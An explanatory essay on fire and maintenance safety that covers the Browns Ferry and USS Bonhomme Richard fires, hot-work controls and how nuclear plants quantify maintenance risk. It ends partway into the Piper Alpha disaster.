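The Browns Ferry fire burned for about seven and a half hours. Staff failed to put it out with portable carbon dioxide extinguishers, and it ended only after they accepted the use of water hoses. Peter Crane, who had just joined the NRC when the fire happened, recalled decades later that the fire chief of nearby Athens had wanted to use water but plant staff resisted. Crane posted this recollection under the NRC history, whose author, Tom Wellock, agreed that the fire department had put the fire out.

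The reluctance to use water predated the fire. By the late 1960s, fire experts preferred water even around electrical equipment because it smothers and cools a fire, and insurers' associations recommended it for nuclear power stations. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, disagreed. It had little data on fires in nuclear plants, and its staff feared that water would short-circuit the backup safety systems. With the AEC's encouragement, new plants installed fixed carbon dioxide systems in electrical areas. The cable spreading room at Browns Ferry had such a system but no fire hoses or pipes to supply them.

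That fear was reasonable, since water can cause short circuits. But the fire was also destroying cables, and more of them burned the longer the staff held off using water. The NRC history concludes that early use of water would have greatly reduced the damage and made the reactors easier to shut down.

### A careless test or a bad layout?

The candle was only part of the cause of the Browns Ferry fire. Workers held its flame against exposed foam, in a draught, while both reactors were running and nobody was watching the far side of the wall. The NRC's file lists the cause as "fire, human error".

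The cable layout was a more serious fault than the use of a candle, because it meant that any bad fire at that spot could cause a common-cause failure, disabling every emergency cooling system on a reactor. If the workers had used a harmless test, a welder or an electrical fault might still have started a similar fire there some other day. If TVA had kept the cables for the different systems well apart, the candle fire would probably have disabled only one system.

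*Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976), the report of the NRC's own review group, points out that much of what seemed obvious after the fire had not been obvious before it. In fairness to the designers, the AEC issued the construction permit in 1966 and did not adopt its first fire rule for nuclear plants until February 1971. The rule required owners to minimise the probability and effects of fires and to use non-combustible materials "wherever practical", according to the NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014). An engineering standard on keeping safety circuits independent followed in 1974.

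The work mattered even if the layout was also to blame. A wall separates two rooms only while its openings are closed, and anyone who runs a new cable through it has to open one. Browns Ferry therefore needed both better control of the work and a better layout, and the NRC addressed them in that order.

The April 1975 bulletin dealt mostly with work on running plants. It told owners to consider postponing such work until a shutdown, except for emergency maintenance vital to safety. For work that went ahead, they had to review their control of combustible materials and ignition sources and their provision of fire-fighting equipment. They also had to review whether someone who knew the plant was assigned solely to monitor the work and any unattended adjacent areas, and had a quick way to reach the control room. It also asked owners to recognise that even an electrical fire might need water.

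According to NRC's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*, the Commission did not publish rules about layout until November 1980. These rules, section 50.48 of its regulations and a technical appendix known as Appendix R, took effect in February 1981. The 1971 rule had set an aim and left plants to decide what was practical. Appendix R added specific ways of separating redundant circuits, so that no single fire could prevent a safe shutdown. One option is a gap of at least 20 feet (6 metres) containing nothing combustible, with smoke detectors and automatic suppression. The other options rely on fire-resistant barriers.

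Owners can still ask the NRC to exempt them and accept another way of shutting down. *Safety Deficiencies at Browns Ferry Nuclear*, by NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, objected that TVA intended to rely on manual actions by operators at Browns Ferry without requesting an exemption. Such actions worked there during the 1975 fire, but much depended on them.

### The Bonhomme Richard in the yard

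The USS Bonhomme Richard was an amphibious assault ship, a type that carries aircraft on a flight deck and vehicles and landing craft below. In November 2018 it began a long overhaul in San Diego, including upgrades that would let it carry F-35B jets. The main contractor was General Dynamics NASSCO. The Navy first set the end date as 15 March 2020, then moved it to 15 May and then to 12 July. On the morning of Sunday 12 July, with the work still unfinished, a fire started in the Lower Vehicle Stowage Area, a large hold known as Lower V.

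The U.S. Navy's *Command Investigation into the Facts and Circumstances Surrounding the Fire* (2021), led by Vice Admiral Scott Conn, draws on more than 375 interviews and 26,000 documents, photographs and other records. According to the report, sailors saw a white haze soon after 8 am, but the officer of the deck waited to announce an emergency because the smoke might have had a harmless cause, and at least ten minutes passed before the announcement. The duty officer in charge of the ship was on his first such shift, and his section used personal mobile phones because it had no radios. Nearly an hour after the fire began, a hose team from the base's fire service became the first to get water into Lower V, but it sprayed only briefly, to cool the space. The team left when one member's air supply ran low, and nobody replaced it.

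San Diego's city firefighters also arrived, but their radios did not work with the base fire service's. Both services withdrew shortly after 10.30 am because conditions were getting worse. At 10.50, less than five minutes after the last firefighter had left, a large explosion shook the ship. The fire burned for more than four days, reached 11 of the 14 decks and melted the aluminium superstructure. *Navy Ship Maintenance* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the damage at more than $3 billion. The Navy took the ship out of service 17 years early.

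### The disputed origin

Specialists from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) concluded, partly by ruling out other sources of heat, that somebody had deliberately held a flame to cardboard boxes in Lower V or to flammable vapour near them. The Navy charged a crew member with arson, but a court acquitted him. According to Popular Science's *Watchdog sounds alarm on the Navy’s fire preparedness*, his defence argued that other hazards could have started the fire, including badly stored lithium-ion batteries.

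The acquittal does not prove that the fire was an accident, because a court can clear a defendant without deciding what happened. The command investigation can't settle the question either. Its convening order barred Conn's team from investigating anyone connected with the start of the fire, so the team adopted ATF's finding. In 2025, GAO still described the fire as arson by a crew member, citing ATF and the Navy.

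The evidence about why the fire spread is much better, although it has gaps. Criminal investigators kept Conn's team away from crucial witnesses for months while their memories faded, and the fire destroyed several of the ship's logs. But maintenance records, contracts and photographs survived, and much of what they show does not depend on how the fire started.

### Fire protection that existed on paper

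The crew had suspended regular maintenance on 187 of the ship's 216 fire stations (87%), each consisting of a hose and its connection to the water supply. The Navy calls this "inactive equipment maintenance". Officers responsible for damage control told the investigators that inactive stations should still work, so the 87% are best understood as being in an unknown condition, not as broken. Every station in Lower V and in the hold above it, Upper V, was inactive. After the fire, ATF found that the hoses were not connected at one station near the ramp into Lower V. The records also list 792 of the 807 portable extinguishers as inactive, although the crew had done start-up checks on 292.

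The fire pumps in use all depended on one power supply. The ship had 12 fire pumps, but according to the logs, the same two ran from 25 June until the fire. Both fed the starboard side, so the port side got no water from them when the valves were set, as they usually were, to keep the two sides separate. Both also took their electricity from the same shore connection at the stern. At 9.44 am somebody cut that supply, probably on the orders of the duty officer, who thought the fire was electrical. The ship's hoses and foam sprinklers then had no water, because there was no backup power. The ship's two emergency diesel generators had been out of service since December 2018. A standard requirement for Navy repair work called for a portable 500-kilowatt generator in their place, but NASSCO did not supply one and the Navy's Southwest Regional Maintenance Center did not insist on it, as neither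 knew of the requirement.

The foam sprinklers could have worked until then, at least in part. Four of the six foam stations were out of service. The other two, which covered part of Lower V, had returned to service in April because the ship was about to take on fuel. The checks on them included testing the buttons in the damage control centre, but an electronics technician said those buttons had no power at the time. One sailor told the investigators that his superiors had told him to sign the check as complete even if the system did not work. The chief in charge said both stations had passed. The captain gave two sailors medals for restoring the stations, and the citations praised the work's "zero discrepancies".

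By July, few people on board knew what the foam system could do. The captain thought the two stations worked fully, while the sailor supervising the damage control centre on the morning of the fire thought the foam was completely unavailable. None of the emergency team's 100 drills in the previous year had used foam. Nobody used it in the fire either. Buttons for the Lower V sprinklers were in Upper V, but an open hatch hid them.

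### Fuel, open doors and too many commanders

Lower V also held plenty of combustible material, including dozens of large cardboard containers full of equipment, as well as a forklift, a lifting platform and a tractor with fuel in their tanks. Much of this had come from the hangar, where workers were preparing to lay a new non-slip surface, so a job on one deck raised the fire risk on another. Nobody seems to have checked how the move affected the hold below, though a good system for managing change would have required it.

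Responsibility for the hold was unclear. NASSCO had not yet handed it back to the ship, but the crew stored things and held daily meetings there. Department heads sometimes arranged storage with whichever officer was on duty, without asking the department that nominally owned the space. GAO describes the stored goods as the contractor's, but witnesses in the Navy's investigation also mention the crew's ropes, pallets, paint floats and engineering equipment. The contractor and the crew had probably both stored things in the hold, which may be why neither cleared it out.

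Temporary electric cables, air hoses and ventilation ducts hung throughout the ship. A cable through a doorway stops the door from closing, which lets smoke and heat into the next compartment. Shipyards can limit this by using connectors that a sailor can pull apart quickly, but someone still has to close the doors. On 12 July the crew did not set any fire boundaries, the closed doors and hatches meant to confine a fire.

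Then there was the matter of who was in charge. The Navy had several documents on this, and their answers differed:

| Navy document | Command of a fire on a ship under repair |
|---|---|
| The "8010 Manual" on fire safety during industrial work | The captain or duty officer commands inside the hull; the repair organisation commands outside it |
| Instruction 3440.18 on major shipboard emergencies | An area commander coordinates the response under a primary commander; there is no separate command for the outside of the hull |
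| Instruction 11320.23G on base fire services | The fire service's commander directs the firefighting; the captain remains responsible for the ship |

In 2017 the Navy's regional staff in San Diego, commenting on a draft of Instruction 3440.18, warned that it could activate several command structures at once and cause "significant confusion". Navy headquarters staff rejected the comment and published the instruction in November 2018. The captain of the ship, the commander of the base and the head of the repair centre all told investigators they had not known of the instruction before the fire. During the fire, the captain did not take control of the firefighting, and many people assumed that the base's fire service had. Eventually the commander of Expeditionary Strike Group 3, who had no assigned role in such a fire, took over and improvised an organisation.

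The Navy wrote the 8010 Manual to prevent a repeat of the May 2012 shipyard fire that led to the loss of the submarine USS Miami. The manual required drills in which the crew, the yard and the fire services practised together. The Bonhomme Richard's crew had failed in 14 successive drills to get water or foam onto a simulated fire within the time limit, and somebody above the crew should have acted on those results.

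### What the Navy has changed since

The U.S. Navy's inquiry led to 139 recommendations and named 36 people for possible disciplinary or administrative action. *Navy Takes Accountability Actions after USS Bonhomme Richard Fire Investigation* (U.S. Navy, 2022) records that in July 2022 the Pacific Fleet's commander finished deciding the individual cases and the Secretary of the Navy issued a letter of censure. The fleet also began unannounced fire safety inspections.

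The results look good so far. The Navy counted 15 major fires on its ships from May 2008 to July 2020, 13 of them during maintenance, and GAO found none between then and its December 2025 report. If maintenance fires had continued independently at the earlier rate of slightly more than one a year, the chance of having none in the next five and a half years would be about 0.3%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. This assumes that the amount of work and what the Navy counts as a "major" fire have stayed much the same. The calculation also can't show which of the many changes reduced the number of fires.

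Oversight of contractors is still weak. Before the 2020 fire, the Navy had issued many formal requests to correct fire safety problems, including a severe warning, but they carried no financial penalty and the problems continued. For the six ships GAO examined in 2024 and 2025, the plans that let the Navy deduct money for poor work included no deductions for breaking safety standards. Contractors also have to follow only the parts of the 8010 Manual that the Navy has written into their contracts. The Navy is also short of people who could check for safety problems. The Maritime Executive, a shipping magazine, reports from the same audit that most of the repair centres GAO met with had delayed hiring fire safety staff because of federal limits on recruitment, and that one ship's crew was 45% below its normal strength for a yard period.

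The cost of compliance is not a convincing reason to leave these gaps. One private shipyard estimated that complying with four chapters of the manual would cost about $1.5 million, according to a Navy review of submarine fire safety. Even if a yard had to spend that on every ship, preventing a single $3 billion loss would cover compliance for 2,000 ships. The Navy estimated that fires during ship maintenance cost it more than $4 billion between 2008 and 2022, according to an earlier GAO report.

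### Hot work and how to control it

Hot work is work that produces flame, sparks or enough heat to start a fire, such as welding, grinding and cutting with a torch. Fires started by hot work had destroyed ships long before 2020. In 1942, sparks from a torch set fire to the liner Normandie in New York while workers were converting it into a troopship.

One of the deadliest cases was a fire on 9 August 1965 in an underground silo near Searcy, Arkansas, that held a Titan II, an American nuclear missile. Workers were modifying the silo with the missile in place and full of propellant, although the Air Force had removed its warhead. The modification had put 55 people in a deep shaft with few ways out. When the fire broke out there, the lights failed and smoke filled the space. Only two of the workers escaped, and most of the 53 who died suffocated. The missile did not explode. Air Force investigators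 concluded that a welder had probably damaged a hydraulic line and ignited the fluid that sprayed out, but one of the survivors disputed that any welding was going on.

The best control is to avoid the flame. A fitter can cut a pipe with a saw or a water jet instead of a torch, or join two pieces with bolts instead of a weld. At Browns Ferry, a strip of tissue paper would have shown the draught as well as a candle did. Cold methods can be slower, and some joints need a weld, so applicants for a hot-work permit should have to explain why a cold method won't do.

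If the flame is necessary, workers next remove whatever it could ignite. Under OSHA's general welding rule, they should move combustible material at least 35 feet (about 11 metres) away or shield it. The rule also covers openings in walls and floors within that distance, because sparks can pass through them into the next room. Inside tanks and pipes, the crew has to clean out flammable residue and test the air for gas before lighting anything.

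A fire watch is a person who looks for fire during the work and after it ends. The watcher needs a working extinguisher and a way to raise the alarm, and should have no other job. When the dome of Montreal's Biosphere caught fire during welding in 1976, the welder's extinguisher was empty. Browns Ferry should have had a second watcher in the reactor building, because the draught was blowing into it.

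The watch has to continue after the welder leaves because a spark can smoulder for hours in insulation or rags before anyone sees a flame. OSHA's general rule requires at least half an hour. The National Fire Protection Association, whose codes many American employers follow, raised its minimum from half an hour to an hour in 2019. An hour is still too short to catch the slowest fires, so high-risk sites add patrols or temporary detectors for several more hours. Patrols help only if guards carry them out. After the sailing ship Cutty Sark burned during restoration in London in 2007, investigators found that a vacuum cleaner left running overnight had overheated, and that the guards had been absent and had falsified their inspection logs.

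None of these precautions would have stopped an arsonist on the Bonhomme Richard, and they would not necessarily have stopped a battery fire, since neither involves hot work. Emptying Lower V and keeping the fire protection working would have helped against any ignition source, so a yard should not rely on controlling flames alone.

Some protection has to go out of service during a long overhaul, because crews need to repair the pumps and pipes themselves. Whoever switches it off should provide something that does the same job: a temporary pump for the water main, a portable generator for the emergency diesels, people on patrol for the smoke detectors. The replacement also has to survive the fire it is meant for. When the Bonhomme Richard returned from the shipyard in December 2019, its temporary pumps and their generator stood in Upper V and did not run continuously. In an emergency, a fire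 marshal was supposed to run there and start them. A fire in Upper V would have cut him off from the only pumps. (The repair centre later told the investigators that the ship had had no water main at all for over two weeks, so it isn't certain that even this arrangement was in use.)

Before removing a system, a yard should test its replacement, tell the crew and the fire services how to use it, and set a date for restoring the original. If there is no adequate replacement, the yard can postpone the hot work or reduce the fuel nearby. Yard work and missing protection are worse together than either is alone because their effects multiply. Suppose that a ship in normal service has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fire each month, and that 1 fire in 100 gets out of control. The chance of an uncontrolled fire is then one in a million each month. If yard work makes a fire ten times as likely, and disabled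 protection makes it 30 times as likely to get out of control, the risk is 300 times as high. These numbers are invented, but nuclear power stations now make detailed calculations like this before they take equipment out of service.

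## How nuclear plants calculate the risk of maintenance

Since November 2000, a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4), has required American nuclear power plants to "assess and manage the increase in risk" from proposed maintenance before they start it. The rule covers tests as well as repairs, and it applies whether the reactor is running or shut down. It sets no limit on the risk, and according to the NRC's *Technical Basis for Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), it neither prohibits nor explicitly discourages taking risks.

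Plants therefore needed a way to tell a routine job from a dangerous one. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, provided one in its *Industry Guideline for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (2015), usually cited as NUMARC 93-01. The NRC endorses this guideline and expects most plants to quantify the risk of maintenance while their reactors are running.

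### Core damage frequency

Accidents that damage a reactor's core are too rare for a plant to estimate their frequency from its own history. Analysts instead use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which breaks an accident into steps that happen often enough to leave records. They list the initiating events and estimate how often each occurs. For each event, they work out which systems would have to fail before the fuel overheated, and how likely each failure is. Multiplying these numbers gives the yearly frequency of one accident sequence, and adding up the sequences gives the core damage frequency, or CDF. A CDF of 0.00001 a year means about one such accident, on average, in 100,000 years of operation.

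*Risk Impact of Maintenance and Other Activities with Regard to Plant Areas* (Vrbanić and Bašić, 2013) gives a small example in which a reactor trips (shuts down suddenly) about once a year. The fuel still produces heat after a trip, and the steam generators remove it as long as pumps supply them with water. Two of the three emergency pumps have electric motors, and each fails about once in 100 demands. Vrbanić and Bašić assume that both fail together once in 1,000 demands, to allow for common-cause failure (a single cause disabling both). The third pump runs on steam and fails once in ten demands, so all three fail together once in 10,000 demands.

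The operators would then try to supply the steam generators with the main pumps, which normally feed them. If that failed too, they would pump water through the reactor itself and let it out again. Each of these attempts has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, mainly because people have to take the right action in time. The whole sequence therefore has a frequency of

1 a year × 1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1 in a million a year

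These are round numbers, accurate at best to the nearest factor of ten, and a full PRA covers many more sequences. To find the effect of taking a pump out of service for repair, the analyst sets that pump's probability of failure to one and recalculates the CDF.

### The added risk of one job

CDF is a rate, so the risk of a job also depends on how long the plant stays in the altered state. The usual measure that combines the two is the incremental core damage probability (ICDP), the extra probability of core damage that builds up while equipment is out of service. The formula appears in NRC's *Maintenance Risk Assessment and Risk Management Significance Determination Process* (2026), a manual for grading violations of the rule:

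ICDP = (CDF in the actual configuration − CDF with no maintenance) × hours ÷ 8,760

There are 8,760 hours in a year. The "configuration" is the set of equipment in and out of service. The second core damage frequency (CDF), which is subtracted from the first, assumes that everything in the model is available. Subtracting the plant's baseline CDF instead would hide part of the added risk, because the baseline already includes an average amount of maintenance. The Nuclear Energy Institute accepts either figure.

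Suppose that taking an emergency diesel generator out of service raises the CDF from 0.00001 to 0.0001 a year. For a job of 72 hours and one of 14 days (336 hours), the formula gives

(0.0001 − 0.00001) × 72 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.00000074, or 0.74 in a million

(0.0001 − 0.00001) × 336 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 0.0000035, or 3.5 in a million

Section 11.3.7 of the guideline suggests these thresholds, though plants may choose others to suit their design:

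| ICDP of the planned configuration | Response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Normal work controls |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Consider factors that the calculation leaves out, and take risk management actions |
| Above 10 in a million | Do not normally enter this configuration voluntarily |

The three-day job needs only normal controls, while the 14-day job needs risk management actions. These actions become necessary after about 97 hours, so a three-day job that overruns by just over a day also falls in the middle band. Separate thresholds, ten times stricter, apply to accidents that release a large amount of radioactivity early.

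A short job can have a low incremental core damage probability (ICDP) even if the plant is in a very dangerous state during the work. At a core damage frequency (CDF) of 0.001 a year, a hundred times the figure without maintenance, eight hours of work add only 0.9 in a million to the probability of core damage. The Nuclear Energy Institute therefore advises plants to think carefully before exceeding a CDF of 0.001 a year for any length of time, and to do so only if they know which events would cause the damage.

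The risk from small jobs also adds up. Fifty jobs like the three-day one would each count as routine, but together they would add 37 in a million over a year, nearly four times the plant's risk with no maintenance. The guideline suggests adding up the risk at plants that routinely reach the action thresholds, but this plant would never reach them. Other parts of the maintenance rule give some protection, because they require plants to set performance criteria for important equipment, which can limit how long it is out of service.

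### Risk management actions and their credit

The simplest way to manage the risk is to schedule jobs so that dangerous combinations do not arise. The Nuclear Energy Institute also describes four categories of action. The first makes people aware of the risk, for example by briefing the crew, getting the operators' agreement or asking the engineer who knows the system to attend. The second shortens the job. The crew can lay out the parts beforehand, practise on a mock-up or work around the clock. The third reduces the size of the risk. Managers can keep other crews away from the backup pumps or arrange a substitute for the equipment that is out of service. The fourth sets a limit on risk that the plant does not normally exceed by choice.

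Some of these actions change the ICDP directly. For example, shortening a job lowers it because the plant spends fewer hours at higher risk. Nobody can calculate the effect of a briefing, so the NRC credits such actions by convention when it grades a violation. It reduces the assessed risk by half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, for effective actions in one or two categories, and tenfold for actions in three or more. Inspectors give no credit for anything already in the calculation, and the credit does not lower the ICDP that the plant calculates before the job.

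The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission demonstrates the procedure on an invented plant. The plant's managers plan to take a heat exchanger, a circuit breaker for the cooling water system and an emergency diesel generator out of service for 100 hours, and calculate an incremental core damage probability (ICDP) of 10 in a million. They overlook contractors using cranes nearby and simultaneous work on a battery and in the switchyard, which connects the plant to the grid. The job also takes 18 hours longer than planned, partly because parts are missing. With the overlooked work and the delay included, the ICDP is 82 in a million.

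Most of the difference comes from the overlooked work, which made every hour seven times as risky as the managers had thought. The overrun added little, because 118 hours at the original rate would have given about 12 in a million. To grade the mistake, the inspectors subtract the original estimate and the 1 in a million that normal controls would have allowed. This leaves 71 in a million, which is a "yellow" finding, the second most serious of four colours. The plant took no risk management actions, but three categories of them would have lowered the grade to "white".

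No measurements support the size of the credit. A briefing can count for the same threefold reduction as a standby generator that the calculation left out. The NRC also does not apply the categories strictly. In another of its examples, the plant acts in only two categories, but the NRC treats it as having taken three or more actions.

### When the crew causes the upset

In the 72-hour example, maintenance removes some protection while upsets continue to arrive at their usual rate. A crew can also cause an upset, for instance by working on the wrong relay or hitting an electrical cabinet with a crane. This disturbance risk needs its own calculation:

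disturbance risk = chance that the job trips the plant × chance of core damage after that trip, given the equipment already out

The following numbers are invented. A 12-hour job on some relays has a 2% chance of tripping the reactor. Two trips in a million lead to core damage if all the plant's equipment is available, compared with 50 in a million if the diesel generator from the earlier example is out of service.

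With the diesel out: 0.02 × 50 in a million = 1 in a million

With the diesel available: 0.02 × 2 in a million = 0.04 in a million

With the diesel out for those 12 hours, the ICDP is 0.12 in a million, assuming the usual rate of upsets. Adding the disturbance risk raises it to 1.12 in a million, above the first threshold, so a planner who considers only the missing diesel will mistake the job for routine work. Waiting until the diesel is back in service reduces the disturbance risk by a factor of 25.

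Shortening a job can increase the total risk if hurrying makes a disturbance more likely. If the crew finishes the relay work in half the time, the ICDP from the missing diesel falls to 0.06 in a million. But if hurrying doubles the chance of a slip, the disturbance risk rises to 2 in a million, and the faster job is nearly twice as dangerous overall. Laying out parts in advance saves time without making slips more likely.

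Vrbanić and Bašić use a coarser method that planners can apply early, before the schedule is fixed. They multiply the frequency of an upset by the chance that the remaining protection fails and by the duration. A job with a strong effect on either of the first two raises it tenfold. One of their examples concerns a trip in which the main feedwater pumps stop as well, during about three and a half days (0.01 years) of work. They calculate the last row of this table, and the other rows follow from the same figures:

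| State of the plant | Upsets a year | Chance that protection fails | Risk over 0.01 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 in a million |
| One emergency pump out | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 in a million |
| Work that could stop the main pumps | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 in a million |
| Both at once | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

The two increases multiply, as they did in the shipyard example. The two jobs may be in different buildings and under different supervisors, so someone has to compare the schedules. Vrbanić and Bašić recommend planning by location as well as by system, because a room can contain pipes and cables for equipment unrelated to the job.

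Actual upsets show how large the second factor can be. The NRC's 2002 *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* includes two in which people's mistakes disturbed a plant's electrical connections. At Beaver Valley in October 1993, a maintenance crew accidentally applied 125 volts to circuits in the switchyard. Ten breakers opened, and Unit 1 lost its electrical load. At Sequoyah in December 1992, a circuit breaker that nobody had tested before installation failed, and the plant lost grid power. Neither event damaged a core, but the researchers estimated the chance of core damage at 62 in a million for Beaver Valley and 110 in a million for Sequoyah. A job with a 1% chance of causing an upset like Sequoyah's would therefore have a disturbance risk of 1.1 in a million.

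### Estimating human error

Analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people make such mistakes. *Dynamic HRA in outage from literature and outage personnel interview perspectives* (Kling, Liinasuo and Karanta, 2022), a report from the Finnish research centre VTT, describes the usual three classes of human action. Actions in the first class take place before any upset and can leave equipment unable to work. Those in the second cause the upset, like the slip in the relay example. The third class is the operators' responses afterwards.

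To find the chance that a pump is in the wrong state when the plant needs it, an analyst goes through the tests, repairs and calibrations that disable the pump. Each includes steps that somebody must reverse at the end, such as closing a valve. The analyst first gives every possible error a deliberately pessimistic probability and runs the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). For only the errors that noticeably change the result, the analyst then studies the procedure, the working conditions and the chances of catching the mistake in detail.

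Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fitter forgets to reopen a valve in one job in 100, and that the person who checks the work misses the error one time in ten. The valve then stays shut after one job in 1,000. If a later flow test catches nine of every ten remaining errors, this falls to one in 10,000.

These multiplications assume that mistakes are independent, which is often wrong. Suppose there is no flow test and the same two people service a second pump the next day. If the errors were independent, both valves would stay shut once in a million times. But if the fitter misunderstood the procedure on the first day, he will probably misunderstand it on the second, and the checker may misunderstand it too. If the chance of a repeat is one in two, both pumps are unavailable once in 2,000 times. Giving each pump to a different crew, or testing the first before anyone works on the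 second, makes a repeat less likely.

For the 2002 study, researchers at a national laboratory in Idaho looked for such errors in 48 events at American plants, nearly all from 1992 to 1997. They did the review for the NRC. They found no human contribution in 11 of the events. In the other 37, they counted 220 latent errors and 50 active errors, which either caused the upset or occurred in the response to it. Each of the 37 events involved several errors. Faults in maintenance or in the control of maintenance work contributed to 76% of these events, compared with 81% for design and 54% for operations.

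Of the 58 maintenance errors, 54 were latent, whereas 41 of the 72 operations errors were active. An analyst who studies only the errors the crew might make during the response will therefore miss most of maintenance's contribution. The researchers also warned that analysts often discard small errors after the first pessimistic screening, even though such errors can combine across several systems.

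The 76% comes from events that the researchers selected because the chance of core damage was at least 1 in 100,000 and human performance seemed important, so it does not describe all events at nuclear plants. Their figures for how much of the risk came from human error are even less reliable. The study's summary gives an average of 62%, but the individual figures for the 23 events that the researchers could model average about 92%, and the study does not explain the difference. The individual figures are high partly because the researchers attributed a component's whole failure to people if poor maintenance, training or procedures had influenced it at all. The study also left out what people did well, although operators brought every event to a safe end.

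### Gaps in the calculation

Some of the software that plants use does not account for changes in the frequency of initiating events, and the NRC tells its inspectors to watch for this limitation. Such a program would put the relay job at 0.12 in a million instead of 1.12. Vrbanić and Bašić add that these programs often leave out equipment that is not classed as safety equipment, even though work on it can trip the reactor. The Nuclear Energy Institute advises plants to consider whether a job will make an upset much more likely, but its example of a significant increase is tenfold or more, so a plant could follow this advice and still ignore a job that makes a trip three times as likely.

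Fires caused by the work are mostly outside the calculation. The guideline leaves welding, disabled fire alarms and open fire doors to the plant's fire protection programme, on the grounds that other regulations already cover them. A candle in a cable opening, as at Browns Ferry, would not raise the ICDP. When plants take equipment out of service that would protect the core in a fire, they do have to consider the risk, and the guideline offers a simple table for this. Under the table, normal controls are enough for up to three days, even with no such protection left. That is reasonable only if nobody is doing hot work nearby, so the Nuclear Energy Institute wants maintenance planners and fire protection managers to coordinate their schedules. Dividing the subject between two programmes makes it easier to overlook a combination of dangerous work and missing protection.

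The models are another source of error. For the January 1996 event at the Wolf Creek plant, an earlier analysis for the NRC had put the chance of core damage at 210 in a million. The Idaho researchers used a newer model and got 5,200 in a million, 25 times as much. For an event at Arkansas Nuclear One in May 1996, the estimate fell from 560 to 9.6 in a million. The action thresholds are only a factor of ten apart, so errors this large could put a job calculated at 0.74 in a million on the wrong side of a threshold. The calculation is more dependable for comparing two schedules at the same plant, because many of the model's errors affect both.

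### Maintenance at power or in an outage

A plant can do much of its maintenance either while the reactor is running or during an outage, when the reactor is shut down for refuelling and repairs. The Nuclear Energy Institute argues for doing much of it while the reactor is running. Its members earn money when their reactors run, but its safety arguments are sound. The systems that remove heat from a shut-down reactor matter most during an outage, so crews can often service them with less risk while the reactor is running. Some other systems have more backups available then. Spreading the work over the year also means that fewer jobs need the same specialists at once.

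During an outage, the reactor is already shut down, so a maintenance error cannot trip it, and operators usually have more time to respond if cooling fails. But crews have to switch off some safety systems, fewer of the remaining ones start automatically, and cranes carry heavy loads through the plant. Many workers are also new to the site. Kling and colleagues report that 500 employees and nearly 1,000 outside workers took part in the 2020 outage at Loviisa in Finland.

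According to estimates from 2013, outages account for 25% of the core damage frequency at the Finnish reactors Olkiluoto 1 and 2, and 61% at Loviisa. If each outage lasted three weeks, a day of outage would be about five times as risky as a day at power at Olkiluoto and 26 times as risky at Loviisa. Moving a given job out of the outage would not necessarily reduce its risk by that much, because part of the outage risk comes from refuelling and heavy lifting, which have to happen then anyway.

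Planners therefore have to decide job by job whether to do maintenance at power or during an outage. Work that could easily trip a running reactor is usually better left for an outage, and work on shutdown cooling is usually better done at power with the backups in service. If a repair would need a special shutdown, planners should also count the risk of stopping and restarting the reactor.

Risk assessments for shutdown are generally qualitative, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, so planners usually have a number only for the risk of doing the work at power. For an outage, the planner checks that the plant will still have enough ways to remove heat, keep water over the fuel, supply electricity, prevent a chain reaction and contain radioactivity. The planner may then have to compare a risk of 3.5 in a million at power with a judgement that cooling during the outage will be adequate.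 Finland's regulator requires plants to use PRA for outages as well, so the outage risk can be calculated, but the estimates of human error behind it are weaker. Kling and colleagues point out that analysts developed most human-error methods for trained control-room staff who follow written procedures, typically for less than an hour. Outage work takes place mostly outside the control room, with less training and fewer procedures, while the state of the plant keeps changing.

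## Piper Alpha, 1988: a pump restarted during its repair

A planner can calculate the risk of maintenance only if the people running the plant know which equipment is out of service. On 6 July 1988, the night shift on the oil platform Piper Alpha started a pump without knowing that a day-shift crew had removed its safety valve. The resulting leak led to 167 deaths, the most in any offshore oil accident.

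Occidental Petroleum ran Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform about 120 miles (190 kilometres) north-east of Aberdeen. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which sat for 180 days. He had to reconstruct the night mostly from witnesses' accounts, because much of the platform lay on the seabed and none of its senior managers had survived. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) summarises his findings.

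### The day and evening of 6 July

Piper Alpha produced oil and gas. Some of the gas condensed into a liquid, mainly propane, called condensate. Two pumps, A and B, could push the condensate into the pipeline that took the oil ashore. Only one was needed at a time. In July 1988 the platform was undergoing major construction and maintenance work. Occidental had planned to shut it down for this work but decided to keep it producing.

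On the morning of 6 July, pump B was running and pump A was out of service for work on the coupling to its motor. Pump A's pressure safety valve was also due for recertification. The two jobs had separate permits. Nobody had started on the coupling, but a contractor's fitter removed the valve, and a crane took it to the workshop. The fitter almost certainly bolted a blind flange over the open pipe.

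At the end of the day shift, around 6 pm, no crane was free to lift the valve back into place, so the fitter suspended the job until morning. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* describes how the maintenance supervisor took the permit to the control room and found the operators deep in conversation. He wrote "SUSP" (suspended) on it and left it on the desk. He gave no spoken or written handover, although the permit stated that pump A was not ready for use.

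At about 9.45 pm pump B stopped and would not restart. Liquid was building up in the system and would eventually have shut down the whole platform, according to IChemE's *Piper Alpha incident summary*. The operators knew that pump A was out for maintenance but that work on its coupling had not begun, so starting the pump seemed reasonable. They couldn't see the gap where the valve had been removed on the floor above, about 8 metres higher than the pump and 15 metres to the side.

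To start pump A, the operators had to restore its electricity and reconnect the compressed air that opened its valves. They probably did this shortly before 10 pm. Condensate then escaped around the blind flange. Lord Cullen thought that as little as 30 kilograms, leaking over 30 seconds, was enough to cause the first explosion.

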